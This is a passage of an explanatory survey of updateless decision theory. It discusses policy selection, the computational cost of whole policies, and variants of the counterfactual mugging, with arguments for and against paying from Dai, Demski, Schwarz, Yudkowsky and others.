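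They also remark that it is somewhat hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observation would choose differently if it selected a rule instead of an action. The numbered copies look like such a problem, but they involve two decisions, and the paper covers only models with one.

In an earlier paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein treat choosing policies and not updating as a single idea. They call policy selection the first of two ideas behind UDT, and describe theories that use it as "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before it updates. They trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing global policies. Their definition does not cover the agent in the third row of the table, which selects a policy after updating.

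They argue that choosing a policy can't do worse than updating, because one of the available policies is to respond to each observation as an updating agent would. An updating agent can't always imitate the best policy. The argument holds for results averaged over the prior, so it won't persuade someone who cares only about the Asked branch.

The second idea Soares and Fallenstein identify is logical counterfactuals, which means supposing, as UDT1 already does, that an algorithm returns the same output everywhere it runs. They use a blackmail case to show that policy selection needs logical counterfactuals. A researcher who has read an AI's original source code will release a damaging virus only if confident that the AI will pay $100 million to stop it. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher has taken the code. A CDT agent that selects policies still pays, because it treats the researcher's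 prediction from the old code as independent of anything it does now. Dai's lookup table had the same weakness when a CDT creator wrote it after Omega's prediction.

### The cost of whole policies

UDT1 compares the outputs available for one input, while UDT1.1 has to compare |Y|^|X| policies, where |Y| is the number of possible outputs and |X| is the number of possible inputs. The problem with two numbered copies has 2² = 4 policies. A problem with ten possible inputs and two possible outputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

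The number of policies grows very quickly when an agent acts repeatedly, because its input is everything it remembers. Suppose it acts ten times, choosing between two actions each time, and makes one of two possible observations between consecutive actions. It could face any of 1,023 situations, which gives 2^1,023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. McAllister pointed out that if there is no limit on how much an agent can remember, the list of policies is infinite and a brute-force search never finishes.

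A ten-part series of forum posts from 2024 describes UDT1.01, an attempt at a method that needs less computation. UDT1.01 returns to choosing one action at a time, and the series examines which environments this works in. The first restriction it considers is that changing an action in one situation should shift the probabilities of later observations by an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations. This makes the environment much simpler to describe and gives a definite meaning to how much an action in one situation influences events in another, including situations that the agent never reaches.

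Restricting the probabilities in this way still doesn't make separate choices safe, as the series shows with a small game. You can take a certain reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if you catch it unprepared and 0 otherwise. The probability that the monster is prepared equals p, your own probability of fighting. Your expected reward is then

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

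This is highest, at 9/16, when p = 1/4. Whether fighting a little more often helps depends on how often you already fight, so you can't evaluate the action without some idea of your overall policy.

UDT1.01 therefore starts from an estimate of that policy. In each situation, it finds the action that would raise expected utility most if the agent took it slightly more often, and takes that action. As the agent gets better at predicting its own behaviour, its policy should move towards a good one without the agent searching the full list.

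Improving a policy by small shifts can stop short of the best policy. In the version of the numbered copies problem without a tie, suppose each copy starts from the estimate that copy 1 answers B and copy 2 answers A, for a total of $20. Any small shift by either copy towards its other answer lowers the expected total, so both keep their answers and never reach the best total of $30.

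## Paying as a test: variants that support or strain the argument

TDT and UDT agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they act differently in the counterfactual mugging. Only the UDT agent pays, because only it still counts the Reward branch once it knows how the coin landed. Paying therefore became the usual test of whether an agent is updateless. Passing the test counts in UDT's favour only if paying is the right thing to do, and people who accept all of Dai's arithmetic still disagree about that.

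### A card game without Omega

People resist paying partly because Omega's offer looks like a trick. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they call equivalent to the mugging, with an ordinary player in Omega's place.

Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then names a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she holds. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by naming the probability he believes. They play only once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

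If Alice draws a Low card and shows it, Bob names 0 and she loses nothing, the best possible result. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will take her silence to mean High, so she would have lost a dollar had she drawn a High card. If she never shows her card, Bob names 1/2 and she loses 25 cents either way.

| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
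| Never show | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Alice is in the Asked branch when she draws Low. Staying silent there costs her 25 cents, but the policy of staying silent saves her 75 cents when she draws High. Showing Low cards only some of the time doesn't help. If she shows them with probability r and Bob knows it, he responds to silence by putting the probability that her card is High at 1/(2 − r). Her average loss is then 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars, which rises from 25 cents to 50 as r goes from 0 to 1.

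The game makes paying seem less strange, since people who want to keep secrets must sometimes stay quiet when they have nothing to hide. But the argument for silence is still that Alice would want to commit to it before the draw. Once she holds a Low card, she saves 25 cents by showing it.

### The case for keeping the money

Someone who refuses to pay can agree that a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the coin toss. Repeating that figure doesn't answer someone who already knows how the coin landed. Handing over the $100 now makes one real person poorer and benefits no one.

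You may well wish you were the sort of person who pays. In Newcomb's problem, you can act on that kind of wish, because taking one box gets you the million dollars even if you never committed to it beforehand. In the mugging, refusing shows that you never committed to paying, and you keep your $100. Yudkowsky defends taking one box by arguing that rational agents should win, and shouldn't let attachment to a way of reasoning cost them money. The refuser can use the same argument against an agent that gives up $100 out of attachment to its prior.

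The intuition that you should refuse gets stronger as Omega asks for more. One critic imagines that Omega asks for your hand, and that your willingness to give it up would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. A UDT agent that values its life far more than its hand should give up the hand.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his example, a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, because agents who refuse attract fewer blackmailers. Schwarz calls this insane because the threat has already arrived and a life without it "isn't on the table". By the same reasoning, someone whom Omega asks to pay can no longer get the $10,000.

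Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also questions whether agents who refuse blackmail do better. They meet fewer blackmailers, but in any actual encounter the agent who pays does better, so the ranking depends on how you measure success. If he were designing an agent to do well over a lifetime, he would change what it wants, not its decision theory. For example, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer shared ruin to submission will also refuse blackmail.

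### What an agent would choose to become

The main reply to the refuser is Yudkowsky's from 2009, that an agent able to rewrite itself before the toss would make itself a payer. In a long forum exchange, one defender of paying extended this reply, arguing that choosing a decision theory means choosing how your future self will decide, and that the natural standard for this choice is expected value given your current beliefs. By that standard, a CDT or EDT agent should adopt something like UDT for the muggings it may face later. It won't switch back when Omega turns up, because by then it will be judging by UDT.

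The defender compared this with going to a shop. Someone who sets out and learns that the shop is closed can reasonably go home, but it would be odd to plan on going even if the shop is closed and then drop the plan on learning that it is. A CDT agent facing Omega is odd in the same way, because it plans before the coin toss to pay if it loses, then refuses on learning that it has lost.

This covers muggings that the agent has had a chance to think about. The critic accepted this but asked about an offer being made now, by a predictor the agent had never considered. The defender conceded that an agent might reasonably refuse a few muggings, depending on the prior it started with, and that only an agent that refused forever would clearly be going wrong. An agent that faces a single problem with no history hasn't had a chance to learn, so any behaviour is reasonable.

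Nesov's original question therefore remains open. Unlike someone who has read the puzzle, the person in the story had no warning and still needs a reason to be bound by what they would have chosen earlier.

### When Omega asks on both sides

Another variant makes the payer richer in the actual world. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to end up with $9,900, while someone who never pays gets nothing. The comparison needs no averaging over branches, and the person who proposed the variant couldn't think of a reverse case in which refusers were certain to do better.

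But you could pay here without caring about the other branch. If you expect to give the same answer on heads as on tails, you can infer from deciding to pay on heads that you would have paid on tails and will therefore receive $10,000. An EDT agent that has updated on the coin can reason like this, although it refuses to pay in the original mugging.

A proposed repair raises the price on tails to $200. Paying $100 on heads then doesn't automatically imply that you would pay $200 on tails, so you have to consider the two answers together:

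| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,800 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$200 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The repair has little effect because an extra $100 is small next to a reward of $10,000. It gives an agent little reason to think it would answer differently, so an updating agent can still treat one payment as strong evidence of the other.

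In either variant, someone who refuses can also argue that, whatever you would have done on tails, you are $100 better off refusing on heads. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two versions of you, only one of which exists. But to justify refusing, you have to assume both that the coin has landed and that your answers on heads and tails are independent. The second assumption is hard to believe if the same reasoning produces both answers.

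The person who proposed the symmetric game also found a way to make the payer's advantage certain in the original mugging. If the agents can bet on Omega's coin at even odds beforehand and the refuser doesn't, a payer who stakes $5,050 on the Asked branch finishes $4,950 ahead either way. In the Asked branch the payer wins the bet and gives Omega $100, and in the Reward branch it loses the bet and receives $10,000. If the refuser does bet, the payer can adjust its own stake to stay $4,950 ahead. But the bet only strengthens the argument where it was already strong, because an agent that can bet on the coin knows about the game in advance and could simply have committed itself to paying.

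### A predictor who rewards refusers

In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader introduced No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega and asks you for nothing. It gives you $10,000 if it works out that you would have refused to pay Omega had you never met No-mega. Yudkowsky replied that he would have no reason to change his answer to Omega unless he knew about No-mega. He would therefore get the money only if No-mega predicted what he would do with that knowledge.

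The reader then put both predictors in a magic box. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. If you know all this before you open the box, the two policies are worth:

Paying Omega when asked: 4,950(1 − p)

Refusing Omega when asked: 10,000p

Paying is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Another commenter used a reward only ten times the payment and got a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31. The commenter concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT agents pay were incomplete and misleading.

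An updating agent can ignore No-mega once Omega steps out of the box, but a UDT agent must still include No-mega in its expected-value calculation, because No-mega's gift depends on what the agent does when Omega asks for money. The Reward branch stays in the calculation in Dai's program for the same reason. If p is 0.4, paying is worth $2,970 and refusing is worth $4,000, so the UDT agent refuses to pay Omega the $100.

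Some commenters replied that you have no more reason to expect No-mega than a third predictor that rewards payers, so the two cancel out. That may be true under most people's priors, but this reply makes the case for paying depend on the prior.

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines a prior that gives even odds to living on Earth or in Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega. The standard claim that UDT agents pay therefore assumes that the prior contains nothing of this kind. Demski thinks that is a large assumption, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and a broad prior can include many worlds like Lizard World.

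### A coin made of mathematics

Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. If you can't work out the digit, this logical coin seems as good as a real one. But you may be able to work it out later and prove that the Reward branch was impossible. A UDT agent that treats the digit like a coin toss still has to pay.

It isn't obvious what prior the agent should use. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it doesn't allow even odds on a digit of pi. An updateless agent would need a prior that leaves out some of the mathematics it can do. Demski and Garrabrant list this problem, which they call logical updatelessness, among the major open questions in decision theory. The prior can't sensibly leave out all mathematics, though. Even people who would pay when Omega uses a remote digit of pi may refuse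 when it uses the first one.

Dai discussed a version with enormous stakes on the forum. One AI wants as many paperclips as possible, another wants staples, and the millionth digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own product or hand the universe to the loser, which would make 10²⁰ of its own. An AI that doesn't yet know the digit should want the winner to hand over control, since that gives it an even chance of 10²⁰ instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. But an AI that already knows it has won gets none of its own product if it hands over control.

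The other participant first thought that the winner should keep everything, because both AIs can find out the digit and neither has to consider the impossible case. Dai asked what the AI should do if it could rewrite itself before it was able to calculate the digit. The other participant wavered, then admitted not knowing how to decide in problems like this. Dai said he was in a similar state.

Demski repeats the ordinary mugging to show how much an agent can lose by never updating. Omega returns every week, always citing the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid. The expected-value calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000, knowing from the start that it would get nothing back. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the same policy would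 earn an average of $4,950 a week in the actual world. Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi and asks whether, as the weeks go by, the digit's other value still seems just as real.

He tentatively suggests that an agent should eventually update on any given fact. Such an agent would pay for a while and then stop, but it could still learn to pay when the coins are independent. He also raises the objection that an agent expecting to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. He answers that nobody has proved that a UDT agent wouldn't rewrite itself either.

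If you trust your prior, you can't expect to do better by updating. In a thought experiment, you can trust it because the coin is stipulated to be fair, but a real agent is still finding out which prior to trust. Demski imagines an AI that is meant to act on humanity's prior and has narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. We would want that AI to find out which is right and then update.

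### The debate since 2023

Dai has become less confident in UDT. In his 2023 post on how puzzling decision theory had turned out to be, he wrote that he was really not sure whether UDT was on the right track and described most of the problems on his list as wide open. One of those problems concerns the values of someone who refuses to pay. People seem to care about themselves in particular, as the person who is here now, and UDT's utility function cannot express that.

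Another of Dai's problems weakens the argument from self-modification. Suppose most of a population follows TDT or UDT, a few members follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate because most of their opponents reason as they do, while the CDT agents defect and do better. A CDT agent in that population has no reason to become a UDT agent, which Dai thought removed a major argument for UDT.

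A commenter suggested that the advantage comes from belonging to a small group that cares only about itself. Dai replied that a lone TDT agent among CDT agents gets no such advantage. The example shows that an agent free to rewrite itself won't always choose UDT, but it is about cooperation and doesn't show that refusing Omega is right.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, answered that later progress supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, but none of the old attempts to formalise it. Dai remained sceptical that her approach would work out.

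A 2024 forum post argued that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems of this kind. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to others, but they can also exploit that dependence. An updateless agent has to use its prior to decide how much dependence to allow, so agents with different priors may fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that he did not see updatelessness as a fear of information. He wrote that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it reacts to what it learns as its past self would want. The post's author agreed but still saw no convincing reason to expect highly intelligent agents to arrive at priors that would let them coordinate.

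In 2026, Elias Schmied proposed treating paying as loyalty to your past self. You make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. You then pay Omega to honor that commitment, even though paying is still irrational under ordinary decision theory. Like Schwarz's proud CDT agent, you get the benefits of being predictable without adopting a new theory of rational choice.

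The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who had blogged about Von Korff's work in 2007, commented that which act is rational and which decision algorithm is rational are different questions, and their answers needn't agree. He compared this to the old dispute among utilitarians over whether to judge single acts or general rules. Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who makes such a commitment still doesn't follow functional decision theory, and will lose to agents who committed themselves first. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough.

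Another commenter pointed out that the commitment covers only what you learn after making it, so it leaves out many possible muggings. You would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self, but you would not burn to death for one.

Dai didn't want to give up the word "rational" until he had ruled out a more elegant account, on which you should simply do what is rational every time. Schmied doesn't think his own framing works in the end either. He thinks you can't say whether paying is rational without first settling some metaphysics, including whether the other branch is real.
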